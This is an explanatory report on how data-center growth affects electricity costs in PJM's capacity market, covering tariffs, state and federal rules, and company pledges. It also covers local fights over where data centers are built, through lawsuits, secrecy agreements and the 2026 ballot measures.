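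The single price makes a small rise in demand very costly. In a hypothetical region that needs 100,000 megawatts, plants offer that much for $50 per megawatt per day or less, and the next offers are $300. Capacity costs $1.8 billion a year. If new data centers raise demand by 3%, PJM has to accept the $300 offers, and the bill rises to $11.3 billion. The data centers pay only $0.3 billion of that. The original customers pay almost $11 billion, six times as much as before, for the same amount of capacity. In practice, the jump is smaller because PJM buys somewhat less capacity as the price rises, but new demand still raises the price for everyone.

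The price in most of the region rose more than ninefold in one auction. The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column has estimates from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets.

| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Total value | Amount due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not estimated |
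| 2025-26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026-27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027-28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028-29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the four expensive auctions to data centers, BTW Media reported. That is about $440 for each person in the region over four years, though businesses pay much of it.

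The monitor gets these figures by estimating what each auction would have cost without existing data centers and those PJM expects. For 2026-27, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that including them raised the auction's value by 82.1%. The estimate includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, so it overstates the cost to everyone else. It also can't account for how power companies would have changed their offers without data centers.

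### Is it really the data centers?

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM more than its new customers. They estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how many plants to buy will cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data and makes part of its analysis available only to clients, but others also dispute the model. PJM counts a plant only for the power it expects the plant to deliver in an emergency. Gas plants failed badly in a 2022 winter storm, but PJM's market monitor has argued that the storm is a poor guide to future winters because PJM has since changed how it operates. PJM sees too little evidence that the problem is gone, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

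Both explanations can be partly right. A stricter way of counting plants reduces supply, data centers increase demand, and either can raise the price when the market is tight. The $12 billion and the $29.4 billion therefore probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the same costs twice, and neither figure refutes the other.

### What reaches a household's bill

Capacity for a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the grid's busiest hours would have cost about $1.80 a month at the 2024-25 price and would cost almost $20 at the 2028-29 price. For a factory that draws 10 megawatts, the monthly cost would rise from about $8,800 to about $99,000. These figures are only illustrations, since PJM's formulas adjust the amount and suppliers often buy ahead.

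How much of this a customer pays depends on the state. New Jersey's utilities buy their power through the market, so its residents are fully exposed to price increases, and their average bills rose by about 17% to 20% in 2025. A utility that owns its plants both pays and receives the auction price, which largely cancels the increase. For this reason, PJM (2026) cautions that the $16.4 billion from the latest auction is not the amount customers will pay.

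Capacity is only one part of a bill. In July 2025, PJM expected that year's auction to raise some customers' bills by 1% to 5%, on top of the much larger jump from the year before. PJM's total wholesale power costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, and data centers accounted for 9% of that total, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Fuel, ordinary demand and grid upkeep also affect bills. So data centers have had a large effect on the capacity part of bills but a moderate effect on the whole.

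Living far from data centers does little to protect customers from higher prices, because the capacity auctions for 2026-27 onward each cleared at one price across the whole region. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and demand there raises capacity prices in New Jersey, where residents have no vote on whether a Virginia county approves another data center.

### A cap on the price, and still too few plants

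In December 2024, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines and wholesale electricity. He argued that the auction's prices were unreasonable. The settlement capped the price at around $325 and set a floor of around $175. In April 2026, FERC extended both limits to cover supply through May 2030, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

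The cap has probably saved customers more than any other measure. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in its first two auctions. PJM calculated that without a cap, the price in the July 2026 auction would have been $554.72 in most of the region and the total $13.3 billion higher. Those figures assume that power companies would have made the same offers either way.

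But the cap doesn't add supply. The July auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM thinks it needs to keep outages to about one day in ten years, and the previous auction fell short by a similar amount. Only 525 megawatts of what PJM bought, less than 0.4%, came from new plants and upgrades to old ones, so nearly all of the $16.4 billion will go to existing plants. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7% of PJM's capacity payments through 2033 will support new supply.

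Critics of the cap say it keeps the price too low to attract investors. The new gas plants PJM uses as a benchmark would need $663 to $813 per megawatt per day in their first year, at least twice the cap. Yet a higher price might not have helped much. A data center can be running in two to three years, while planning and permitting alone can take more than three for a gas plant. Manufacturers of large turbines have long backlogs, and the cost of a new gas plant in the region rose from about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to around $3,000 by early 2026. PJM (2025) said developers had more than 46,000 megawatts of approved but unbuilt projects. An auction that guarantees a price for only one year gives them little reason to hurry. While new plants can't be built quickly, raising the cap would mostly send more money to the owners of existing ones.

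### The backstop purchase

PJM next planned to buy the missing capacity separately, under contracts of up to 15 years and at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. Buying all 6,831 megawatts at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The White House and the governors of all 13 states had agreed in January 2026 that data centers should pay these costs unless they bring their own supply or agree to use less when power is short.

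PJM couldn't bill data centers directly because states control retail rates. It proposed to divide the cost among areas according to their expected growth and let states and utilities assign each area's share to its data centers. If they had no way to do that, the cost might fall on all customers in the area. In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess," according to the headline of Howland (2026), *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*.

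The delay may have saved a good deal of money. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by early November utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630. If PJM had signed 15-year contracts for the full amount in the autumn, customers could have been paying until the 2040s for plants that few data centers needed. The July auction relied on the older forecasts, so if the new ones are right, some of its cost was also for demand that will come late or not at all.

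Forecasts can overstate demand because a developer may ask several utilities to power the same project and build only one. PJM now counts a large project as firm only if it has both a financial commitment and a service, construction or long-term supply agreement. The next auction, for 2029-30, was scheduled for December 2026.

### Stranded cost

A single utility faces the same danger when it builds equipment for one customer, who may then use less of it than promised, or none. The cost of equipment left underused in this way is called a stranded cost.

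Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on lines and substations for a data center that has asked for 1,000 megawatts. The data center uses only 400 megawatts and pays for that share, $20 million. The utility's 500,000 households have to cover the other $30 million, or $60 each per year.

Suppose the data center had signed a contract to pay for at least 85% of the power it requested. It would pay $42.5 million, and the households would cover the remaining $7.5 million, or $15 each. If it used 900 megawatts, it would pay $45 million with or without the contract, so a minimum costs nothing to a firm that forecasts its needs well.

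The length of the contract matters as much as the percentage. Lines and substations can last 40 years. If the data center closes when a 12-year contract ends and nobody else wants the capacity, households could have to pay the whole $50 million, or $100 each, though the yearly cost falls as the utility pays off its equipment. The contract also needs security, such as a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company, because developers often set up a separate company for each site, and that company may not have the money to make the minimum payments.

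### AEP Ohio's minimum

AEP Ohio delivers power in and around Columbus, where data centers used about 100 megawatts in 2020 and about 600 in 2024. Requests for more power grew so quickly that the company stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. In 2024 it asked the state's utilities commission for special rules, and the commission approved them in July 2025.

The result is a large-load tariff, meaning special electricity terms for very big customers. It applies to new data centers of more than 25 megawatts, on these terms:

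- They pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less.
- The commitment lasts 12 years, including up to four years in which the data center builds up to its full demand.
- They have to show that they can afford it.
- They pay an exit fee if they cancel the project or cannot meet their obligations.

Under the previous 60% minimum for large customers, each household in the example above would have paid $40 a year instead of $15.

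Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, opposed the plan and backed a rival settlement with lighter terms. They argued that AEP Ohio was discriminating against data centers, because a factory that used just as much power would not face the same rules. The objection has some merit, since an empty steel mill leaves a substation unused just as an empty data center does. AEP Ohio answered that nobody else was asking for nearly as much power. The commission sided with the utility, the state's consumer advocate and its own staff.

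After the tariff took effect, requests for new data-center capacity in AEP Ohio's territory fell from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. AEP Ohio saw this as proof that many of the requests had been speculative. A large share probably were, since a developer with a real customer has less to fear from paying for 85% of the capacity it orders. But some developers may have taken real projects to utilities with easier terms, and the totals don't distinguish those projects from speculative ones. The remaining 13,000 megawatts is still more than 20 times what the area's data centers were using in 2024.

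The drop helps other customers even before anyone pays a minimum, because the utility can plan its lines around fewer speculative projects. It has less effect on the price of capacity. AEP Ohio owns lines, not power plants, so its households still buy capacity at the PJM price, which data centers in any of PJM's 13 states can raise.

### Virginia's new rate class

Virginia's largest utility, Dominion, owns most of the plants that serve its customers, so the state's rules could cover generation as well as lines. In November 2025 the State Corporation Commission created a new class for customers of 25 megawatts or more that use power steadily around the clock. From January 1, 2027, they must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the line capacity and 60% of the generation capacity they reserve.

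If $20 million of the $50 million in the example is for lines and $30 million is for plants, a data center that used 40% of what it had reserved would pay $17 million for the lines and $18 million for the plants. Households would cover the remaining $15 million, or $30 each. The lower minimum for plants makes some sense, because Dominion can sell spare generation to others through PJM, while a line to an empty building is worth little to anyone.

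Defining the class by size and steady use also avoids part of the objection that technology firms raised in Ohio. Most customers in the class will be data centers, but the rule doesn't name them.

A separate rate class lets regulators see what data centers cost the system and charge them for it. Virginia's legislative research agency found in 2024 that the state's data centers were paying their share under the existing rates. But it estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's costs by 2040, because the new plants and lines would be expensive and many of them would serve everyone. A minimum payment protects households if a planned data center never arrives, but it doesn't prevent these increases when one arrives on schedule and needs expensive new plants.

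### Texas decides who loses power first

Texas's 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more and mainly addresses blackouts and phantom projects. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they are requesting power for a similar project elsewhere in the state. The fee is trivial for a serious developer, so the disclosure probably does more than the fee to expose duplicate requests.

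Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency before homes lose power. If data centers switch off or run their own generators when electricity is scarcest, the grid needs fewer plants to serve them.

Who pays for transmission lines is less settled. Texas has divided most of that cost according to each customer's demand at the grid's peak in each of the four summer months. A data center can avoid most of the charge by predicting those four peaks and running on its own generators during them, which households can't do, and still use the lines for the rest of the year. The law told the state's utility commission to review the method and gave it until the end of 2026 to change its rules.

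### Federal action on large loads

Texas can do this largely on its own because most of its grid is separate from those of other states. Elsewhere, FERC controls charges for interstate transmission and states control retail rates. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to set national rules for connecting large customers, and the proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers within 60 days or change them, according to its announcement. It chose this approach instead of writing one rule for all of them. The orders cover faster connection studies, flexible service and data centers sited beside power plants. They also tell the operators to keep transmission costs from shifting onto other customers and to be more open about those costs. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested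 defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts, twice the threshold in Ohio and Virginia.

Data centers beside power plants are a difficult case because they can use very little of the grid day to day but still rely on it when the plant breaks down. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for these data centers. Commissioner Judy Chang worried that other customers will have to pay more if the data centers take little or no transmission service and contribute little to its cost, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

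PJM also proposed that new large customers who hadn't secured their own new supply should be the first to lose power in a shortage. Its board wanted to leave additional demand of this kind out of future auctions so that it wouldn't raise the price for everyone. This was the most direct answer yet to the problem in the auction, and it resembled the recommendation by PJM's monitor that new data centers be required to bring their own generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, saying that the cutoffs intruded on the powers of the states and seemed discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

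PJM's auction is regional, so a state that regulates its own data centers gets only part of the benefit, because data centers in neighboring states still raise its prices. PJM could apply one rule across the region, but FERC has told it that much of the power to do so belongs to the states. On October 8, the Energy Department urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and lines that serve them (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

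In November, PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible use, data centers that bring their own capacity, and showing costs more clearly. A joint review could at least match a data center with a plant that will be ready at the same time.

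### What the companies have promised

Technology firms have also made their own promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. They agreed to build, bring or buy the generation they need, to pay for the upgrades that deliver it, and to pay whether or not they use the power.

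The last promise is a real shift, because it is essentially the principle of the Ohio tariff that several of these firms had fought a year earlier. But the pledge sets no penalty for breaking it, no outside body is responsible for checking it, and households can't enforce it. It would protect customers best if utilities wrote its terms into contracts and state commissions approved them, because a commission can order a utility to collect what a contract requires.

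A company that promises to "pay its own way" may also mean only that it will cover its own bill, or that it will cover the price increases its demand causes for others too. In the imaginary auction above, the new data centers paid the market price for every megawatt they used, but the original customers still paid six times as much as before. Anthropic went further than covering its own bill in February 2026, when it promised to cover price increases that its data centers cause for other consumers, as well as the cost of grid upgrades. That requires estimating what prices would have been without the data centers, and such estimates are easy to dispute. Building new plants in time avoids this dispute, since the extra supply offsets the extra demand.

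### When new demand lowers rates

New customers can also make electricity cheaper. A utility's poles, lines and plants cost about the same however much power it sells, so higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that the states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average prices fall after inflation. Growth of 10% was associated with a drop of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Pacific Gas and Electric, the California utility, has said that each 1,000 megawatts of new data centers could lower its customers' bills by 1% to 2%. The company profits from growth, but the claim is plausible because its fixed costs are very high.

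Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it takes $100 million a year of new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $83. If it takes $300 million, the fixed cost rises to 10.8 cents and the same household pays about $83 more. At $200 million, the new equipment costs as much per kilowatt-hour as the old, and the household pays the same as before.

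Rates therefore tend to fall where the grid has spare capacity and the data center uses what it reserved and can cut back at the busiest hours. They tend to rise where the utility has to build at today's prices or the expected demand doesn't materialize. The Berkeley study mostly covers years when many states had spare capacity. It also found an association, which may partly reflect companies that use a lot of power choosing places where it is cheap.

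PJM no longer has that spare capacity. Its customers may still gain from sharing the cost of local lines with a data center, but in states like New Jersey the higher price of capacity can easily outweigh that gain, because customers pay it to every plant, not only the new ones.

Flexibility is the condition that companies can meet fastest. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found room in PJM for 76,000 megawatts of new demand if those customers cut their annual use by an average of 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth. Another study they cite estimated savings of $15 billion to $16 billion a year if large customers connected without a guarantee of uninterrupted power. Both results come from models, and a data center that serves customers around the clock may not be willing to stop. Its operator could run generators instead, which would keep electricity bills lower but pollute the air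 around the site.

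## Who decides where data centers are built

Utility commissions can make a data center pay for its power lines, but a city council or county board usually decides whether it may be built beside a neighborhood. In 2025 and 2026, many residents learned that their officials had been working on a project for months before the first public hearing, and turned to lawsuits and ballot measures to undo it.

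### From the land purchase to the public hearing

The order varies, but a large project usually goes through five stages:

1. A developer finds land near high-voltage lines and buys it, or pays for an option to buy it, often through a separate company with an uninformative name.
2. The developer approaches local officials, who may sign a non-disclosure agreement and give the project a code name. Staff then study whether the roads, water supply and grid can support it.
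3. If the zoning doesn't allow a data center, the developer asks the elected board to rezone the land. The board may first have to amend its comprehensive plan, the long-range map that guides zoning decisions. The law requires public notice and a hearing.
4. The developer negotiates its taxes. The local government may offer an abatement, which cuts the property tax for a number of years.
5. Staff issue building permits, and state agencies decide on wells and air pollution.

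Residents normally have no right to be heard until the rezoning hearing. Some never get a hearing because the land is already zoned for industry, as it was for xAI in Memphis, or because the area has no zoning.

Developers buy land through separate companies for ordinary business reasons. Sellers would ask for more money if they knew the buyer was a technology giant, and using a different company for each site keeps one project's debts away from the others. But neighbors who look up the owner of a field cannot tell who is planning to build there or how that firm has behaved elsewhere. The developer QTS fought for its Virginia project in court as GW Acquisition Co., and Bobcat Tucson Water LLC owns the wells for a data center in Arizona.

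### Putting an end date on secrecy

Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, tried to limit non-disclosure agreements after a dispute over a data center called Project Blue. In September 2025, its supervisors limited how long agreements with developers could stay secret. The county's lawyers reportedly concluded that it could not amend existing contracts, so the limit covered only new ones (Ferguson, 2026, *Another secret data center*).

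One of the older agreements concealed another data center, proposed for 160 acres near the town of Sahuarita. County staff had been evaluating it for months as "Project Gravel", according to records requested by the Tucson Agenda, a local newsletter (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*). In September 2026 the supervisors changed the policy again, this time affecting existing agreements, and added environmental reviews for economic development projects (Cree, 2026, *Pima County to revise data center rules*).

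An end date helps residents only if it falls well before the rezoning vote. The county's policy also binds only the county. A city, a utility or a state development office can still sign its own agreement about the same site, so a state law would be more effective. Legislators in several states proposed bans in 2026.

### The Digital Gateway

The idea for the Digital Gateway, in Prince William County, Virginia, came partly from local landowners and homeowners who wanted to sell to data-center developers. They approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The plan grew to 22 million square feet of data centers, which QTS and Compass Datacenters were to build on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park.

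The board amended its comprehensive plan in November 2022 to designate the corridor for data centers. The next year Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project, beat the board's chair in a primary and won the general election. In December 2023, weeks before Jefferson took office, the outgoing board approved the rezonings after a long hearing. The hearing lasted roughly 27 hours, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

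A homeowners' association, the American Battlefield Trust and several residents sued over the rezonings. Virginia law and the county's own ordinance require the county to advertise a rezoning hearing in advance, on a fixed schedule, so that people have time to study the plans. The county's notices for the December hearing did not meet those requirements. In August 2025 Judge Kimberly Irving of the county's circuit court voided the rezonings, and on March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed.

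A strict notice rule makes sense even though the 27-hour hearing suggests that many people had heard about it, because a court can't know who else would have come or what they would have found in the documents with more time. A fixed schedule spares judges from guessing, and the county can easily follow it.

The courts ruled on a notice error and did not decide whether data centers belong beside a battlefield. A county can usually fix such an error by advertising again and holding another vote, but by then the county had a different board, which withdrew from the appeals in April. Compass also withdrew, and QTS continued alone until July 2, when it dropped its petition to the state supreme court and ended the project. The lawsuits had delayed the rezonings long enough for the board elected in 2023 to affect the outcome.

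The appeals court left the 2022 plan amendment in place, so another developer could cite it when asking for a rezoning. The current board seems unlikely to approve one. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026) reported that, five days after QTS gave up, the board unanimously refused to amend the plan for another data-center project of nearly 2,000 acres.

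Developers can sue as well. In neighboring Loudoun County, two companies have sued the county and its board for denying applications for a data center and a substation (Key, 2026, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*). A board that rejects an application needs a lawyer and reasons that a judge will accept.

### Project Blue without Tucson

Project Blue's site was outside Tucson's city limits, on 290 acres that Pima County owned. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, and rezone it. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the city would supply its water. In July a local newsroom, Arizona Luminaria, reported that a county memo identified the company behind the project as Amazon's cloud-computing business. On August 6, after crowded public meetings, the city council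 voted unanimously against annexation.

Beale went ahead with the project outside the city. It switched to a cooling system that uses much less water, and the state's utility regulators approved its power contract that December. By October 2026 crews had cleared the desert brush from the site. Beale has drilled its own wells, and the state lets the project draw about 31 million gallons (96 acre-feet) of groundwater each year, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). That is roughly what 300 Arizona households use. Beale expects to finish the first phase by the end of 2028.

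Tucson's city council could refuse only city water and annexation. The county controlled the land, state agencies controlled the groundwater and the power contract, and all of them gave their approval. The council's refusal still changed the project, because a data center without city water had to be designed to use less water. By refusing, the city gave up the taxes and the authority over the site that annexation would have brought.

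Residents also put pressure on Beale's suppliers. In July 2026 a recycling and green-waste business in Tucson stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash, Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*. The pressure worked quickly, but it can't stop a builder that has another source of water.

### What voters decided in 2026

By November 13, 2026, American voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers. The side that wanted limits won 46 of them, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Forty-one of the measures were on the ballot on November 3, in ten states, and 21 of those were in Ohio. The table follows the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

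| Kind of measure, November 3 | Number | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | passed | Forbids new data centers |
| Partial ban | 12 | passed | Forbids large ones, or all with narrow exceptions |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | passed | Halts projects until it expires |
| Zoning for areas outside towns | 2 | passed | Limits data centers to suitably zoned land |
| Voter approval for big projects | 2 | passed | Adds a public vote to the approval process |
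| Financial guarantees | 1 | passed | Attaches a condition to some tax breaks |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | passed | None |
| Advisory question in favor | 7 | failed | None |
| Rezoning of particular land | 4 | failed | Land stays residential |
| Data centers as a new use at one site | 1 | failed | Site stays closed to them |
| Outline of terms for one developer | 1 | failed | Removes the village's guide for negotiations |
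| Extra review of big developments | 1 | failed | Existing procedure continues |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory. Councils could legally ignore the results, but members who did so risked losing the next election.

The most direct votes were on specific sites. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city rezoned four parcels for a $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and submitted 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and in November voters rejected all four rezonings. The developer could look for other land or request rezoning again, but it cannot build there under the present zoning.

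A ban covers a whole town, but it generally can't stop a project that already has its permits, and a state law can override it. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio towns approved what Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, called outright bans. Bonatesta counted only three full bans in Ohio, probably because Ballotpedia classes a ban with even narrow exceptions as partial.

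Voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Having three thresholds is sensible because a project can fall below one and exceed another. Project Blue's permits allow it about 86,000 gallons a day, far below the water threshold, but its 290 acres would still trigger a vote under Grove City's rule.

Some voters used tax rules instead of zoning. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for any tax incremental district of more than $10 million. In such a district, the city uses the growth in property taxes from a site to pay for roads, pipes and other improvements there. Perry, Ohio, now requires developers of very large data centers to provide financial guarantees before they get certain tax incentives, much like the security that utilities demand against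 stranded costs.

Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents are organized, so they don't sample opinion evenly, but polls also show opposition to data centers. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cited a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which 11% of Americans supported building an AI data center in their community. Trapnell cited a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

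### Harwood, the exception

In September 2025, the city council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data center by the Texas company Applied Digital. Residents later voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved another large development (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the Applied Digital project.

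Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the rules would have covered other businesses and cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. That is a fair objection, because a small city can't easily pay for an independent review. Mike Swartz, who supported the measure, said the speed of the first project had "blindsided" residents. Other supporters blamed a campaign against the measure for its defeat, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). The result shows that most voters in Harwood did not want these review rules, a weaker conclusion than Greenwood's headline suggests.

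### The December votes

On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center that was already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city's two measures bring the year's total to 49, and the side that favored limits has won 46.

These bonds work mainly as a tax arrangement. The city issues them to pay for land and equipment, then leases the property to the developer, whose payments cover the debt. The developer also makes an agreed payment to the city in place of ordinary property tax. The ceiling on the bonds is more than eight times the project's reported $6.6 billion cost, perhaps because $50 billion of it covers equipment, and AI computers need replacing every few years.

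Clarksville's council approved the two bond ordinances in July, and 425 signatures on each petition forced the referendum. Platt (2026) reported in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that opposition had begun only after crews started clearing trees. By then, residents could vote on how the project was financed but not on whether it went ahead. Voters elsewhere in Arkansas have more time because several cities and counties there have passed moratoriums. Independence County passed the latest one in August, according to Platt (2026) in *Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead*.

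On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on data centers of 2,500 square feet or more, about the size of a large house. Town officials lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet in November. The moratorium would last until early June. If Hollis hasn't written permanent rules or extended the moratorium by then, developers can apply under the old rules.

Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on a ban on data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. The limit applies to the combined demand of several data centers, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one project into smaller ones. Residents put the ordinance forward by petition (Thompson, 2026, *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use*) in response to Stark Power's plan for a data center with its own gas-fired generators. They have raised concerns about noise, infrastructure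 costs and how close the site is to schools (Achterling, 2026, *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*). Unlike Clarksville, Mandan votes before any construction or city approval.

### Petitions that never reached a ballot

Some opponents of data centers in Missouri have tried and failed to force a public vote. In Independence, residents petitioned against tax incentives for a data center, but the city said its charter did not allow a referendum on the incentives, and a judge agreed in March 2026. In Joplin, opponents of an annexation and rezoning collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

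In Marana, north of Tucson, opponents submitted about 2,800 signatures against the rezoning of 600 acres for another Beale project. The town clerk rejected the petitions because they lacked the legal descriptions of the properties. The group then tried to withdraw them, but the clerk refused. A residents' group sued over the rejection, and a company linked to Beale sued because the town would not allow the withdrawal.

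The city council in Mason, Michigan, avoided a referendum on its data-center ordinance by repealing it, 4 to 2. Opponents had wanted to overturn the ordinance because they considered it too weak. Mayor Russell Whipple said that waiting for the referendum would have suspended the ordinance and left the council unable to act for five months. After the repeal, the council could pass a new ordinance, or the same one again, at its next meeting.

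### The case for saying yes

Local officials who support data centers mostly want the tax revenue. Data centers contain very expensive equipment and need few public services, since they bring few new children to local schools. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the share of local revenue they supplied ranged from less than 1% to 31%, according to a 2024 study by the state's legislative research agency. That money can pay for teachers or lower homeowners' taxes.

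A tax abatement reduces what a county collects from a data center, but the remaining revenue may still be large. Suppose a county with 10,000 households and a 1% tax rate has a data center with $5 billion of taxable equipment. The full tax would be $50 million a year. If the county abated 65% of it, it would still collect $17.5 million, or $1,750 per household. This revenue falls as the computers age, unless the company replaces them. A county that relies on the money in its budget takes on some of the company's risk.

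Data centers create few permanent jobs for the land they use. The Virginia agency found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people, although as many as 1,500 may work on its construction. At 50 permanent jobs per building, the Digital Gateway's 22 million square feet would have employed about 4,400 people, or two per acre. This estimate is consistent with QTS's promise of thousands of jobs.

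Virginia exempts data centers from its sales tax on equipment, which costs the state nearly $2 billion a year, or more than $200 per resident. Counties collect property tax from the data centers they host, while taxpayers across the state help cover the lost sales tax. In 2026 Senate Democrats tried to end or phase out the exemption, but Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats preferred to keep or reform it, citing jobs and investment. The disagreement contributed to a budget impasse.

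If every county refuses data centers, AI services become scarcer and more expensive for everyone, including people in those counties. This is a national argument for building, but it doesn't show that a particular county should accept a particular site. Developers can respond to a refusal with a better site, quieter cooling and more generous terms.

### When the state takes the decision

West Virginia removed the local veto for some projects in 2025. Its House Bill 2014 bars cities and counties from applying their zoning, noise and land-use rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". The host county keeps 30% of the property tax from these data centers, and half goes toward cutting the state income tax. The county therefore loses most of the tax revenue that might have persuaded residents to accept a data center.

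A data center stays in one place, so it does not fit the usual argument for preemption, which is that anything crossing borders needs uniform rules. But its power demand and exhaust cross borders, which gives a state reason to review a site even when the county supports it. The state could add its own review and leave the local one in place.

A statewide ban would also take the choice away from towns, including those that want a data center. In March 2026 Ohio's attorney general cleared a campaign to collect signatures for a constitutional amendment banning data centers of more than 25 megawatts. The campaign needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. The 47 measures that voters had decided by mid-November were all local.

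### Where refused projects go

Opponents of data centers worry that each refusal sends the next project to a place less able to object. In 2026, the debate in southern Arizona moved from Tucson to Marana, Sahuarita and rural Cochise County. SpaceX has proposed a data center near Willcox Playa, in Cochise County, that would be Arizona's largest (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). When xAI needed more power in 2025, it put turbines across the state line from Memphis.

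These cases don't prove that refusals cause the moves. Demand for computing is growing so fast that developers may be applying everywhere with cheap land and a power line, and SpaceX might have chosen Cochise County regardless of what Tucson decided. A proper test would compare applications in counties whose neighbors passed bans with applications in similar counties whose neighbors did not.

Places differ in their ability to object. The Digital Gateway's opponents included a homeowners' association and a national battlefield charity, and they sustained their case for more than two years. Marana's petitioners lost at least their first attempt because the paperwork lacked a property description, which a lawyer could have supplied. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) tied the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution,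 and to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years before most of these towns voted.

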